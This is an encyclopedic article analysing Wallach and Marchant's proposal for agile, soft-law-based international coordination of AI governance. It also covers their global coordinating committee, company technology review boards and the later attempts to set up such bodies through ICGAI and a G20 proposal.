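# Wallach and Marchant's proposal for agile international governance of AI and robotics

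## The pacing problem and the first proposal for a coordinating committee, 2011–2015

*Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics* (2019) is a four-page article by the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the law professor Gary Marchant in the engineering journal Proceedings of the IEEE. They argue that legislatures and regulators work too slowly to govern artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics by traditional means. They propose coordinating committees that would keep track of everyone involved in governing the field and would rely mainly on voluntary rules. They had first developed the idea for the United States between 2013 and 2015, building on research into law and technology that Marchant and colleagues published in 2011.

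The proposal depends on a distinction between hard law and soft law. Hard law consists of rules that a government or court can enforce directly, such as statutes, regulations and treaties. For example, a US statute requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to update its ozone standard periodically. *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) defines soft law as measures that set substantive expectations government cannot directly enforce. Examples include professional guidelines, private standards, codes of conduct and the Nano Risk Framework, a voluntary nanotechnology programme from the chemical company DuPont and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group.

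### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the gap between how fast a technology develops and how fast law and regulation respond. Marchant studied it with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert in the Pacing Project at Arizona State University, and the three edited the resulting book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011).

In a chapter of that book, Marchant argued that technology is speeding up while lawmaking slows down. Computing power and biological knowledge had grown exponentially for decades, and DNA sequencing, the resolution of brain scans, internet connections and nanotechnology patents had followed similar curves. Over the same period, legislatures, regulatory agencies and courts had become slower to react. Marchant added that lawmakers tend to write rules as if circumstances won't change. The US Congress, for instance, tied its requirements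 for meeting the ozone standard to the standard then in force, although the same statute required the EPA to keep revising that standard. After a revision, enforcing the old requirements as written would have been absurd.

Wallach and Marchant argued in 2019 that, because of the pacing problem, regulators will usually have no suitable rules ready when a new AI application begins to affect society. Any rules they rush into place will probably be obsolete almost at once. Wallach and Marchant concluded that traditional regulation yields "no regulation or bad regulation".

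The evidence is weaker than that conclusion. Growth curves for chips and patents show how fast technology grows, but not how often existing law fails to fit a new product. The ozone case looks more like careless drafting than like technology changing faster than the law, since Congress had ordered the revisions that caused the trouble. Lyria Bennett Moses, another contributor to the 2011 book, examined laws made for a single technology and agreed that they tend to assume the current state of the technology will last, but concluded that whether to adopt such a law depends on the technology and the context.

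In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland answered the objection that the law could wait until a technology nears the market. By then, he argued, the technology may be "locked in", meaning that so many other systems depend on it that changing course is difficult. Lawyers who follow a technology early also cause less delay when it arrives. These are good reasons to pay attention early, but they don't establish who should do so or with what powers.

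Slow regulation was only part of the problem. Marchant told ASU News, in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), that regulators have traditionally looked at safety and efficacy, while new technologies also raise questions of privacy, autonomy and human enhancement. A faster agency would still lack the authority to deal with most of these questions.

Most of the remedies Marchant proposed in 2011 were reforms to hard law: faster rulemaking, specialised courts, compulsory reviews, broad principles in place of detailed rules, and sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. He also proposed self-regulation and free-standing institutions devoted to a single issue. The coordinating committee would combine these last two.

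### Too many initiatives

Soft law offers a way around slow legislatures because any organisation can write a code or a standard, but that also means many organisations write them. Marchant and Wallach made this proliferation their second complaint about the governance of new technologies in *Coordinating Technology Governance* (2015), an article in the policy magazine Issues in Science and Technology.

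Marchant and Wallach's main case was American nanotechnology policy in the 2000s. The National Nanotechnology Initiative largely coordinated the work of several federal agencies and also held its own meetings. The Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington, ran the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies. The International Council on Nanotechnology brought companies and other interested parties together to discuss safety. The National Science Foundation set up research centres at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. Campaign groups issued recommendations, and the standards bodies ISO, ASTM and IEEE opened discussions. Marchant and Wallach counted more than a dozen significant soft law initiatives for this one technology.

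Wallach and Marchant granted that the variety of governance efforts was in some ways a strength, but complained that the efforts never combined into the "critical mass" that might have made a difference. The article documents the crowding well but has much less on its effects, and it identifies no particular hazard that went unaddressed because two bodies failed to talk to each other. For evidence of harm, Wallach and Marchant turned to biotechnology, where the legal scholar Gregory Mandel had found that the number of statutes and agencies confused companies and the public and slowed both development and regulation. Mandel's finding concerns hard law, so it supports the case for coordination in general more than the case against a surplus of voluntary codes.

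Others had proposed similar bodies. Daniel Fiorino, a former EPA expert, had suggested a "Nano Stewardship Council". A presidential bioethics commission had called for a coordinating body for synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms). Two scholars wanted an advisory committee on geoengineering research (geoengineering is the deliberate alteration of the climate).

### The governance coordinating committee

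Marchant and Wallach wanted each emerging technology to have its own committee, based on the same general design, to act as its "issue manager". They first presented this idea in 2013, in a talk in Phoenix and a book chapter, both titled *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*. The 2015 article called this body a Governance Coordination Committee; they later settled on governance coordinating committee, or GCC.

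A GCC would have no power to make rules and would leave the authority of existing agencies intact. It would collect information on existing programmes, look for gaps and overlaps, and bring the parties together to resolve them. Marchant and Wallach gave the example of small drones. A GCC might point out that the Federal Aviation Administration would not address surveillance and privacy, then work with industry, legislators and campaigners on how to manage and fund a response.

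The committee would also have to look first for a solution in soft law, and could recommend legislation only if every softer option proved impossible or insufficient. Marchant and Wallach wrote in their slides for the 2013 talk that the committee would be "mandated to avoid regulation where possible".

Wallach and Marchant expected the committee to gain bargaining power by requesting legislation only after it had tried everything else. It could warn an industry that the alternative to self-governance was a law, which would probably be more bureaucratic and less adaptable. Legislators would also take the committee's eventual request more seriously, knowing that other options had failed. This reasoning is in tension with the pacing problem, because a company fears the threat of legislation only if it believes the legislature can act in time, and Marchant had argued for years that it usually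 cannot.

A GCC would also try to influence how fast a technology develops. The 2015 article compares a technology to an economy, which can stagnate or overheat. A GCC might encourage research funding or shared test methods in one field, and in another press society to deal with expected problems before products go on sale. Wallach defended slowing some technologies at greater length in his book *A Dangerous Master* (2015). In *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics* (Technology Liberation Front, 2016), a reviewer doubted that anyone can tell in advance which innovations to slow, or which "shared values" should guide the choice, and warned that delay also deprives people of benefits. A committee that could only advise could do less damage than a regulator by guessing wrong, but it would have the same difficulty knowing which technologies to slow.

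Marchant and Wallach recommended a trial in either AI and robotics or synthetic biology, because these fields were new, had few rules and were not yet polarised. Genetically modified food was probably too polarised already. They noted that no agency had jurisdiction over AI's potential risks, although prominent figures such as Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had voiced alarm.

### Precedents

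Wallach and Marchant wrote that nobody had yet built a governance coordinating committee (GCC). The closest was the International Council on Nanotechnology (ICON), which ran forums, a database of studies on the risks of nanomaterials, and a wiki of good handling practice called the GoodNanoGuide. ICON concentrated on science and risk management, whereas a GCC would concentrate on governance programmes.

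ICON was funded mainly by industry members, who each paid $50,000 a year, and this made some non-governmental organisations (NGOs) reluctant to take part. Pearl Chin, an investor who sided with the companies, relayed a Washington Post report on the council's first meeting, in October 2004, in a column titled *Nanotech Environmental Activist Shenanigans*. Representatives of three environmental groups had declined invitations to join. Jennifer Sass of the Natural Resources Defense Council thought the organisers meant well but feared that industry funding would sway them. Pat Mooney of the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation, objected that a council with members from Japan and France still left out most of the world's poor. Chin answered that the groups could have raised their own money, and that companies have to show their products are safe if they want to sell them.

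Chin's reply may be fair to the companies, but it does not help a body whose usefulness depends on who attends. ICON lost these groups before it had done any work they could judge it by. At least one of them was willing to work with business. Environmental Defense, which sent an observer to the meeting but would not join, worked with DuPont on the Nano Risk Framework.

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies (2005–2011) and the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology (2001–2007) became issue managers without any formal mandate. They published influential reports, identified gaps in regulation and gave the parties a place to meet. Each lasted about six years, and Marchant and Wallach listed short lifespan among the limits of the precedents.

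The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, uses committees of 12 to 20 experts with no direct stake in the matter. They meet over a year or two, partly in private, and write a consensus report. A GCC would instead deal openly with the interested parties, sometimes hundreds of organisations, and would not expect them to agree. It would therefore have a better view of political and cultural disagreements, which the expert committees largely leave aside, but it would lack the independence that gives those committees much of their authority.

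### Calo's federal robotics commission

The nearest rival proposal for robotics was *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Brookings Institution, 2014) by Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. Calo also complained of piecemeal policy but blamed a lack of expertise more than a lack of speed. When Toyota drivers reported sudden acceleration, the federal road safety agency could not analyse the cars' software and had to ask NASA for help. Nevada passed the first driverless car law in 2011 with a definition so broad that it covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, and had to replace it. Some critics thought that the Food and Drug Administration had approved surgical robots too quickly. The pacing problem does not explain these last two cases well, because the government acted early and still made mistakes.

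Calo proposed a small federal agency of engineers and lawyers that would fund basic research, advise other agencies and legislators, convene interested parties and file briefs in court cases. It would make no rules at first, but he wanted "the kernel of an agency" that could one day regulate robotics, whereas Marchant and Wallach wanted a body that treats regulation as the last resort. Congress would also give a federal commission its legal standing and budget, while a GCC might be public, private or mixed and would have to earn its influence.

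One reply to Calo applies to both plans. Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) pointed out that Calo's paper did not mention the National Robotics Initiative, two congressional caucuses or the White House science office's coordination work. Marchant and Wallach conceded that having several coordinating bodies for one technology defeats the purpose of a central hub, but they did not explain how a new committee would become that hub rather than one more coordinating body.

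### Admitted weaknesses and open questions

Marchant and Wallach acknowledged in 2015 that soft law is generally unenforceable, does not bring in every company, and gives the public fewer procedural rights than ordinary rulemaking does. In 2019 Marchant added that only the "good guys" comply, not the "bad guys", and that companies sometimes use a code to appear to be addressing a problem that continues. He also wrote that the wording is often too vague to measure compliance, and that voluntary rules reassure the public less than regulation does. Marchant called soft law a "second best solution" that is often the only one available, and suggested that insurers, research funders and others could enforce it indirectly.

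The 2011 book included a study by Brian Rappert of British efforts to write codes of conduct that would keep life scientists' work out of biological weapons. The codes had largely failed to change what scientists do, because they mostly described existing practice. Rappert still saw value in the drafting, which raised awareness and helped people agree on shared aims. On that evidence, a GCC might do more good as a meeting place than as a promoter of codes.

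The practical questions about the committee itself were harder, and the 2015 article offered only preliminary thoughts on them:

- **Authority.** A GCC would have influence if people found it credible, and credibility would come partly from influence. The authors acknowledged the circle. They hoped that respected retired leaders from industry, government, the military or universities would take on the founding of a GCC as a personal mission.
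- **Funding.** Congress could pay for a pilot, or a foundation could. The EPA and the car industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which offered a mixed model. Membership fees were possible, but after ICON the authors advised against relying on industry alone. If companies did pay, neutral experts could stand between them and the money, as in some safety research that the mobile phone industry has funded.
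- **Selection.** The choice of leaders and the size of the staff would probably follow from the source of funds. A steering committee drawn from government, industry, NGOs, science and the public would help to keep the body credible.
- **Accountability.** The article asks to whom a GCC would answer and gives no direct reply. The steering committee is the closest it comes.

The slides from 2013 had ended a similar list with the words "Too complicated? Hopelessly naive?" Two years later, Wallach and Marchant answered that the problems "can be worked out" and that a pilot was the way to do it. *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (2018) still asked who would pay for a GCC and who would hire its staff, and left both questions for its founders to negotiate.

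## The case for an international committee, 2016–2019

Marchant and Wallach designed their 2015 committee for the United States, but they soon concluded that other countries would need similar committees and that these would have to coordinate. In the spring of 2016 Wallach started a project, Building Global Infrastructure for AI (BGI4AI), to build the international part. At a Carnegie Council panel discussion, *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he described the project as "really me", some advisers around the world and three of the other panellists: the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi, and David Roscoe of the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute.

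BGI4AI planned to begin with an international committee and several national or regional ones. Wallach and Marchant called the international body a global governance coordinating committee (GGCC) and expected the eventual body to have another name.

In a talk summarised in Santa Clara University's *how to control ai*, Wallach argued that piecemeal governance is inadequate because the threats from new technologies are global and potentially catastrophic. Wallach and Marchant added that many countries cannot write their own rules for AI. Soft law could help these countries, because a voluntary standard usually belongs to no single agency or jurisdiction and organisations can apply it across borders.

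Wallach and Marchant also complained that companies and researchers from Europe, North America, Japan and South Korea dominated the discussion. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa were less active, although China's Alibaba and Baidu rivalled American companies in developing AI. The Arab world, Africa and much of Latin America had not yet fully expressed their views. Wallach and Marchant concluded that "there is a need for a GGCC."

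The absence of many countries from existing forums doesn't show that they would attend a new one, or have much influence there. Wallach recognised this danger, and told the Carnegie Council audience that a meeting dominated by Europe and America, or by powerful corporations, would not have solved the problem. At a United Nations meeting in July 2026, a speaker cited a preliminary scientific assessment that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, were still not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions of AI governance.

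### Three versions of the proposal

Wallach and Marchant published the international proposal in three texts. The core of the proposal is in their paper for the 2018 conference on AI, Ethics and Society, which describes the committee's functions, its regional counterparts and a plan for a global congress.

The fullest version of the proposal is a chapter in *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, a report that Wallach edited for the Hastings Center and presented in December 2018. The report came out of three workshops, each with 20 to 25 AI developers and experts from other fields. The chapter adds a long passage on what companies should do internally and names the congress the International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI).

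The 2019 article in Proceedings of the IEEE is the shortest version of the proposal and presented it to engineers. It appeared in a special issue on machine ethics, the study of how to give autonomous systems ethical values. In *Machine Ethics*, the issue's guest editors, Winfield, Michael and colleagues, called it a "point-of-view paper" proposing an ethical and legal model that builds on the earlier recommendation to create GCCs. The article's abstract discusses only the pacing problem.

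The chapter shares many paragraphs with the conference paper, with a few important changes. The GGCC would still build whatever institutions it needed to "sustain" its proposals, but the chapter expands this to "sustain and perhaps even enforce" them. The conference paper proposes housing the committee in the United Nations or a new NGO, and the chapter adds the IEEE as a possible home. Wallach and Marchant also became less attached to the committee itself. No country had set one up, and they now wrote that this mattered less than whether the idea was helping people think creatively about governance.

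### What the committee would do

Wallach and Marchant compared the committee to the conductor of an orchestra, who plays no instrument but coordinates the players. They gave it seven functions:

- As a clearinghouse, it would collect and report in one place all significant programmes, proposals and ideas for governing AI.
- It would monitor these programmes for gaps, overlaps and inconsistencies.
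- It would give early warning of new problems that no programme covered.
- It would score programmes on their metrics and on how well they met their stated goals.
- It would provide a forum where interested parties could discuss problems and produce recommendations, reports and roadmaps.
- It would serve the media, the public and scholars as a trusted source of information about AI and its governance.
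- It would convene the parties to a specific problem and try to negotiate a partnership to deal with it.

The clearinghouse would have had many initiatives to collect. Winfield and colleagues counted seven new sets of AI principles in 2017 alone, and noted that more than 20 countries and groups of countries had announced AI initiatives since Canada published its national strategy early that year. The need remains, and NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) still describes initiatives that "have multiplied with little coordination". Cataloguing them requires no authority, and few organisations would have a reason to object.

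Scoring is more delicate because a programme could lose funding or members after a bad score, and the committee would need the cooperation of the organisations it was judging. Wallach and Marchant did not explain who would choose the criteria or whether an organisation could appeal.

The committee would leave most individual uses of AI to the bodies that already oversee each industry. Existing medical law and ethics would cover most medical AI, for example, though Wallach and Marchant thought some coordination might be necessary when guidelines or court rulings conflicted. The committee would focus on gaps and problems that span industries, such as AI weapons, mass unemployment, risks to human survival, and accidents that spread from one system to another.

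### Global and regional committees

National committees and regional ones, such as a Pan-Arab committee, would adapt the GGCC's work to local needs. To explain the division of work, Wallach and Marchant contrasted lethal autonomous weapons with self-driving cars. Only an international agreement can settle whether a treaty should restrict the weapons, but rules for fully autonomous cars can differ from place to place, and many countries, and even states within them, were already writing their own.

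Neither example clearly supports creating a new committee. Autonomous weapons already had a forum in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where diplomats in Geneva had discussed them without reaching agreement. Autonomous vehicles are only partly a local matter. In the chapter, Wallach and Marchant themselves suggested that international standards could speed up the vehicles' deployment and protect people in countries without rules.

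The GGCC would identify best practices, which national committees could vary to suit their own cultures. Wallach and Marchant thought these practices might become "de facto international standards". They had in mind the technical standards of the IEEE and ISO, which countries commonly adopt instead of writing their own.

The comparison works less well for ethics. Wallach conceded at the Carnegie Council that the difficulty begins when standards go beyond technical matters, but added that people exaggerate ethical disagreement and overlook how much consensus there is on broad principles. He may be right about the principles, but two countries can agree that AI should be fair and still disagree about whether a bank may use a system it can't explain.

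### Engineering and ethics before law

Wallach and Marchant used "comprehensive governance" to mean that the committee would consider every kind of remedy. It would first ask whether better design, existing social values or a new norm could solve a problem. If not, it would turn to soft law, and only then to hard law. The 2015 proposal had put soft law ahead of legislation, and the later texts put engineering and ethics ahead of both. The Hastings report accepted that some laws were necessary to deter dangerous practices, protect rights and deal with egregious violations of established standards.

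Engineers can, for instance, design a system to maximise privacy. Wallach and Marchant's example of a new norm concerned a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. They argued that no choice is right, but that a society can decide what it will accept and give manufacturers guidance. Germany has done something like this, although the norm came from its government. According to Winfield and colleagues, the government ruled that such a car may not choose between victims by personal features such as age or gender.

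Another of Wallach and Marchant's examples depends even more clearly on law. They wrote that if societies insist that some person or company must answer for any harm an autonomous system causes, manufacturers will avoid products whose safety they cannot guarantee. They listed this under ethics and engineering, but the legal system would enforce the principle through the threat of lawsuits, so hard law would have to be in place first.

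Wallach and Marchant were also wary of technical fixes and dismissed some as "fanciful gadgetry". Somebody has to work out whether a fix is feasible, how long it will take and what it will cost. They expected scholars and engineers to do most of this work, and the committee to point out fixes that nobody had assessed.

### Technology review boards

Companies would do much of this early work themselves. In the chapter, Wallach and Marchant recommended that companies developing AI set up technology review boards. Research ethics boards already review studies on people and animals, but AI projects often fall outside their review. Developers may build a robot to care for elderly people without testing it on any, and a system that learns from an existing database affects nobody until someone uses it.

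Wallach and Marchant proposed a technology review board to examine what might happen after a system's release. It would consider worst cases, plan for disasters, decide who would be responsible for a failure, check the data for fairness and privacy problems, and assess how widespread use might affect society. Because companies can easily ignore the review board's reports, it would include an AI ethics officer with the power to take concerns to management and the board of directors. Wallach and Marchant also wanted an industry-wide consortium to set testing standards and certify the systems that met them.

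Most of Wallach and Marchant's arguments for review boards concern the limits of testing. Few companies can afford to test a system in every setting, so they test what seems important, release the product and wait for complaints. In effect, users become research subjects without their consent. A system that keeps learning may also behave differently after the tests. Wallach and Marchant borrowed Charles Perrow's term "normal accident" for failures that spread through a tightly connected system even though nobody has done anything wrong, such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

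These arguments also count against relying on a review board, which would miss some of the same failures. Wallach and Marchant accepted that nobody can anticipate every contingency, and wanted the board and the ethics officer to keep monitoring systems after release.

The boards would also be weaker than the human-subjects review boards on which they were modeled. In some countries, a study on human subjects cannot go ahead without such a board's approval. Wallach and Marchant gave the technology review board no such veto, only access to the directors through the ethics officer. A company can also abolish a board that causes trouble. Johnson and Lichfield (2019) reported in *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* that Google dropped an outside council on AI ethics in April 2019 after little more than a week. Nearly 2,500 employees had petitioned against one of its members, the president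 of the conservative Heritage Foundation. That council was a panel of outside advisers, but an internal review board would also depend on the company's goodwill.

### An illustration: a biased lending system

Wallach and Marchant mention an AI system for approving loans that showed racial bias even though applicants' records did not state their race. Suppose a bank trains a similar system on its past decisions. Postcodes and job histories act as proxies for race, and the bank's staff can't explain why the system rejects a particular applicant.

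The bank's review board would compare approval rates for different groups before release. This would be hard because the bank hasn't recorded race and would have to estimate it or ask applicants. If the board found bias, engineers could change the data, correct the results or switch to a simpler model that staff can follow. Management, not the engineers, would have to decide what counts as fair treatment of groups that earlier lenders treated badly. If management wanted to release the system anyway, the ethics officer could go to the directors.

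Suppose the bank corrects the bias but keeps the opaque model because it is better at predicting who will repay. The national GCC learns through its clearinghouse that other lenders are doing the same and that no code covers the practice. It brings banks, consumer groups and regulators together to write one, which requires lenders to test for bias and give reasons for each refusal. Insurers or a consumer-protection agency might then press banks to comply, and the GGCC could recommend the code to other countries. The GCC would ask for a law only if important lenders refused to sign the code, or signed and ignored it.

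Real cases would be less orderly. Many countries already prohibit discrimination in lending, so the bank could be breaking the law as soon as it released the system. The European Union had also legislated on opaque systems in its General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. Wallach and Marchant read it as giving people a right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision. They thought it might be too broad and might hold back innovation unnecessarily, which would fit their view that rules for new technology tend to be bad. Even so, legislators had acted before any coordinating committee existed to consider the problem.

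### The proposed first task

Wallach and Marchant thought an agile process was worth having only if it produced results, and that specific goals would help to shape the new institutions. They described three pressing problems with machine learning:

- Nobody can fully explain how a neural network reaches its conclusions, so investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident.
- Biased or inadequate data lead to unfair or dangerous results.
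- A few companies hold great power over personal data, and individuals often cannot opt out.

The conference paper proposed a global congress on transparency, and the chapter added bias to the agenda. Delegates would write preliminary guidelines for using algorithms that are not fully transparent. They would decide when a learning system could be exempt from transparency requirements, what tests a risky system had to pass before release, and where opaque systems should never be used. They would revise the guidelines after a few years.

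Wallach and Marchant expected that other bodies, mostly North American or European, might already have worked out many of these rules. The congress would meet in a relatively neutral country and give everyone else a chance to endorse or amend them. It could also lay the foundations for a GGCC. More than 70 people attended a planning meeting in New York in September 2018, and Wallach and Marchant reported that the attendees enthusiastically backed holding the congress in late 2019.

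Transparency was a sensible place to start, since it matters in many industries and researchers were already developing tools to explain opaque systems. Wallach and Marchant left the power of large companies over data off the agenda. They gave no reason, but large technology companies had more to lose on that subject than on the other two, and the congress needed them to attend.

### Coordination without authority

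Wallach and Marchant wrote that each existing organisation was "sensitive to competition" and would stay away from a committee that threatened to "usurp its ideas and authority". The committee therefore had to support these organisations and offer services they could not provide for themselves. It would tell them about similar projects, help them avoid duplicating work, and bring their proposals to people who could get them adopted.

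A small research centre with a good proposal and no audience has an obvious reason to join the GGCC. The IEEE and the World Economic Forum, which Wallach and Marchant counted among the most influential bodies internationally, need less help finding an audience. Konstantinos Karachalios, the head of the IEEE's standards association, foresaw the IEEE itself taking on some of the governance of AI. If the IEEE also housed the GGCC, other organisations could reasonably doubt the committee's neutrality.

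The comparison with a conductor makes the job look easier than it is. Musicians follow a conductor because they have agreed to play the same piece, but the organisations that govern AI have different members, funders and aims. If two of them are writing the same standard because neither knows about the other, telling them may be enough. But if a consumer group wants to ban opaque lending systems and an industry group wants voluntary tests, they already know they disagree. The committee could mediate, but either side could walk away. It could also do little about conflicting court rulings, one of Wallach and Marchant's own examples, because only a higher court or a legislature can settle those.

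Moving to the international level also removed much of the committee's bargaining power. The American GCC could warn an industry that it would ask Congress for a law, but a GGCC would have no world legislature to ask and would depend on its national counterparts to make such threats.

An official from the UN's disarmament office asked at the Carnegie Council how soft approaches would make sure that AI systems complied with the law of armed conflict. Wallach answered that even a new international body would find it very difficult to enforce much directly, "at least initially", but that some voluntary standards would take hold, especially those from bodies like the IEEE. In the chapter, Wallach and Marchant left open whether the committees would need "broad legislative and executive powers", depending on what other institutions took on. A committee with such powers would compete with those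 institutions, which they had promised it would not do.

Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, preferred an international regulatory agency, which could help to create uniform standards and inform national policies, tasks similar to some of the GGCC's. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, grouped GCCs with the more decentralised options. This is accurate for authority, which would stay with existing bodies, but the GGCC would centralise information and discussion. An agency with real powers could settle some disputes that a GGCC could only mediate, but governments would first have to agree to create it. A GGCC could start cataloguing and convening without a treaty.

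## Attempts to create an international coordinating body, 2018–2026

Wallach tried to launch the GGCC through the International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI). He began planning the congress in early 2018 with Jim Clark, founder of the World Technology Network, an association of people in science and technology. The Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation in New York, joined as co-convener. According to ICGAI's own history, the organisers held planning meetings in New York and Geneva in 2018 and 2019, and then a series of expert workshops. Clark recalled in *Catalyzing Cooperation*, Carnegie Council's transcript of a March 2021 online event, that volunteers did nearly all the work, with advice from almost a hundred experts.

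### The Prague congress

The Hague, Hong Kong and Singapore offered to host the congress, but the organisers chose Prague. They had hoped to meet in late 2019 but settled on 16–18 April 2020 at the National Museum. They expected up to 450 participants, according to the City of Prague's *Prague co-organises ICGAI Congress*.

Expert groups met in Delhi, London and Stanford to draft proposals. European Commission officials attended a preparatory workshop in Brussels in February 2020. According to GoodAI's *Report from the Expert Workshop on International Governance of AI* (2020), participants thought soft law works better in some countries than in others. They wanted experiments combining the enforceability of hard law with the agility of soft law, and they trusted standards bodies such as ISO and the IEEE more than industry self-regulation.

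The organisers called off the congress about six weeks before the opening because of the pandemic. They moved it to October 2020, then to May 2021, and finally replaced it with two online sessions on 23 March and 13 April 2021.

Wallach described the state of the plans in a May 2020 Carnegie Council webinar, *Agile Global Governance*. China had told him it would attend, and he had invited the Chinese diplomat Fu Ying to be a vice chair. US officials were still considering their invitation a few days before the meeting was postponed. Wallach thought that many hesitant governments would have decided to come at the last minute. Even if they had, attending a three-day meeting would not have committed any of them to a permanent committee.

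The congress had also become less ambitious. Wallach and Marchant had wanted delegates to write guidelines on opaque and biased algorithms. By May 2020 Wallach accepted that the organisers could not choose the delegates or make their numbers proportional, and that little might come of the meeting. When he started, few international bodies had worked on AI. Since then the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the World Economic Forum had all begun to, and governments no longer needed ICGAI to meet. He put more emphasis on including people whom those bodies tended to leave out. An anonymous foundation had offered a matching grant to bring participants from small nations, underserved communities and indigenous populations.

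At the April 2021 session, transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Meaningful Inclusivity in Governing the AI Revolution* (2021), the speakers disagreed about what should come next. Zlatko Lagumdzija, a former prime minister of Bosnia and Herzegovina, called for an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He pointed out that the UN had founded an atomic energy commission in 1946 but had no working agency until 1957. Cordel Green, the head of Jamaica's broadcasting commission, doubted that the existing multilateral system could govern AI inclusively and suggested a popular movement instead. Trisha Ray of the Observer Research Foundation in Delhi said the design of many international forums keeps communities from participating meaningfully, because of the language of the proceedings and the cost of attending.

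### The Global Governance Network for AI

ICGAI's main product was a proposal for a Global Governance Network for AI (GGN-AI). It came out of the Stanford workshop of 20 to 25 experts, including some from governments, Microsoft and Google. They assumed that many organisations would continue to govern AI and looked for a way to make them cooperate. The network would also give a voice to people who are affected by AI but have little say in how it is used.

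According to Wallach, the organisers had aims similar to the plan for the GGCC. They wanted to map which organisation was taking responsibility for what, identify the gaps, and see whether an existing institution could fill each one. They also wanted a broker that all sides trusted.

Wallach and Marchant had not settled in 2015 whom a committee would answer to. Representation was the new element in 2021, when Wallach cited proposals for networks in which each stakeholder group elects its own representatives. Elections would make the representatives accountable to their groups, but someone would still have to decide which groups to include. It is also much harder to determine who belongs to "underserved communities" than who belongs to a company.

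Wallach said that an advisory body on AI that the UN Secretary-General was then planning looked "very similar" to the network, and that the ideas behind the network had influenced it. He had contributed to the work of the UN's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which recommended such a body, and some of the panel's members had helped organise ICGAI. But the panel reported in 2019, before the Stanford workshop, so any influence must have come from earlier discussions. Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, the UN official in charge of the plan, attributed it to the panel's recommendations and to wide consultations.

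### A coordinating committee for the G20

A policy brief from the Global Solutions Initiative, which advises the G20, cited Wallach and Marchant's 2019 article and proposed a G20 Coordinating Committee for the Governance of AI. It would bring together heads of government and important non-state representatives under co-chairs who rotate each year. The committee would coordinate the G20's own groups and outside organisations, follow transparent procedures, watch for new risks, and consult civil society and countries outside the G20. Like the GGCC, it would write no new rules and have no direct power to enforce existing ones.

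A coordinator within the G20 would have an advantage the GGCC lacked, because heads of government can instruct their own ministries and regulators. But most countries are not G20 members and would take part only through consultation, although Wallach and Marchant had wanted an international committee partly because so many countries were missing from the discussion.

The brief also anticipated resistance. G20 members have opposed reforming the group, the great powers might fear losing influence, and large businesses might want to keep their informal access to leaders. The brief therefore suggested starting with a voluntary forum that would not require reforming the G20.

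### Centralised or fragmented governance

Both proposals raise the question of how much to centralise governance. Cihon, Maas and Kemp examined this question using the history of trade, environmental and other international regimes. They defined centralisation as placing an issue under one umbrella body, and fragmentation as a patchwork of institutions that differ in scope, membership and often rules. Most of their considerations apply to a GGCC.

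A central institution has more political power. Environmental treaties, for example, avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Environmental governance has no central institution, and its treaties have worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as a replacement for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although they are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. A GGCC might have noticed the conflict early, but it could only have asked the parties to fix it. Cihon, Maas and Kemp described a similar weakness in the UN's Internet Governance Forum, which discusses issues that cut across institutions but has no mandate even to consolidate principles.

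Centralisation is also more efficient. Fragmented regimes duplicate staff and meetings, and poor countries and civil society groups struggle to attend so many meetings. A GGCC would save its members some research by listing existing programmes in one place. But it would not close any other forum, so small delegations would have one more meeting to attend.

Centralised institutions are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in 8 months, whereas the Uruguay Round of trade talks, with 125 parties, took 91 months. A GGCC should be faster to set up because it needs no treaty. However, ICGAI's three years of voluntary organising produced a proposal but no committee, which suggests that this advantage is smaller than expected.

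Such institutions can also be brittle. Lobbyists need to capture only one body, and a public failure could discredit later, better proposals. Companies would gain little by capturing a committee that cannot make rules, but they would have reason to influence its scores and public information. To protect against this brittleness, Cihon, Maas and Kemp suggested periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, citing the 2011 book on the pacing problem.

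They also described a trade-off between breadth and depth, in which an agreement can seldom have both many members and strict commitments. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement removed most of its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A GGCC would favour breadth entirely by asking for no commitments, which would make it easy to join but also easy to ignore.

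Forum shopping, in which governments or companies choose the venue that suits them, is harder to judge. Rich countries used it to move intellectual property from a UN trade body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries, but campaigners used it to get a ban on landmines by leaving a deadlocked forum for a new one. A GGCC could publicise forum shopping but could not prevent it. Cihon, Maas and Kemp noted that states sometimes move an issue to a powerless forum to placate people at home, and governments might use the GGCC in this way.

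ICGAI's organisers replied that any new body was unlikely to have enforcement authority "at least initially", but could still encourage cooperation and "light coordination". Wallach added in 2020 that neither the leading nations nor the companies wanted a mechanism with much enforcement power. The organisers' reply is a fair answer to anyone who expected a world regulator and addresses much of the worry about slow negotiations, but not the lack of political power or forum shopping, both of which follow from the absence of authority.

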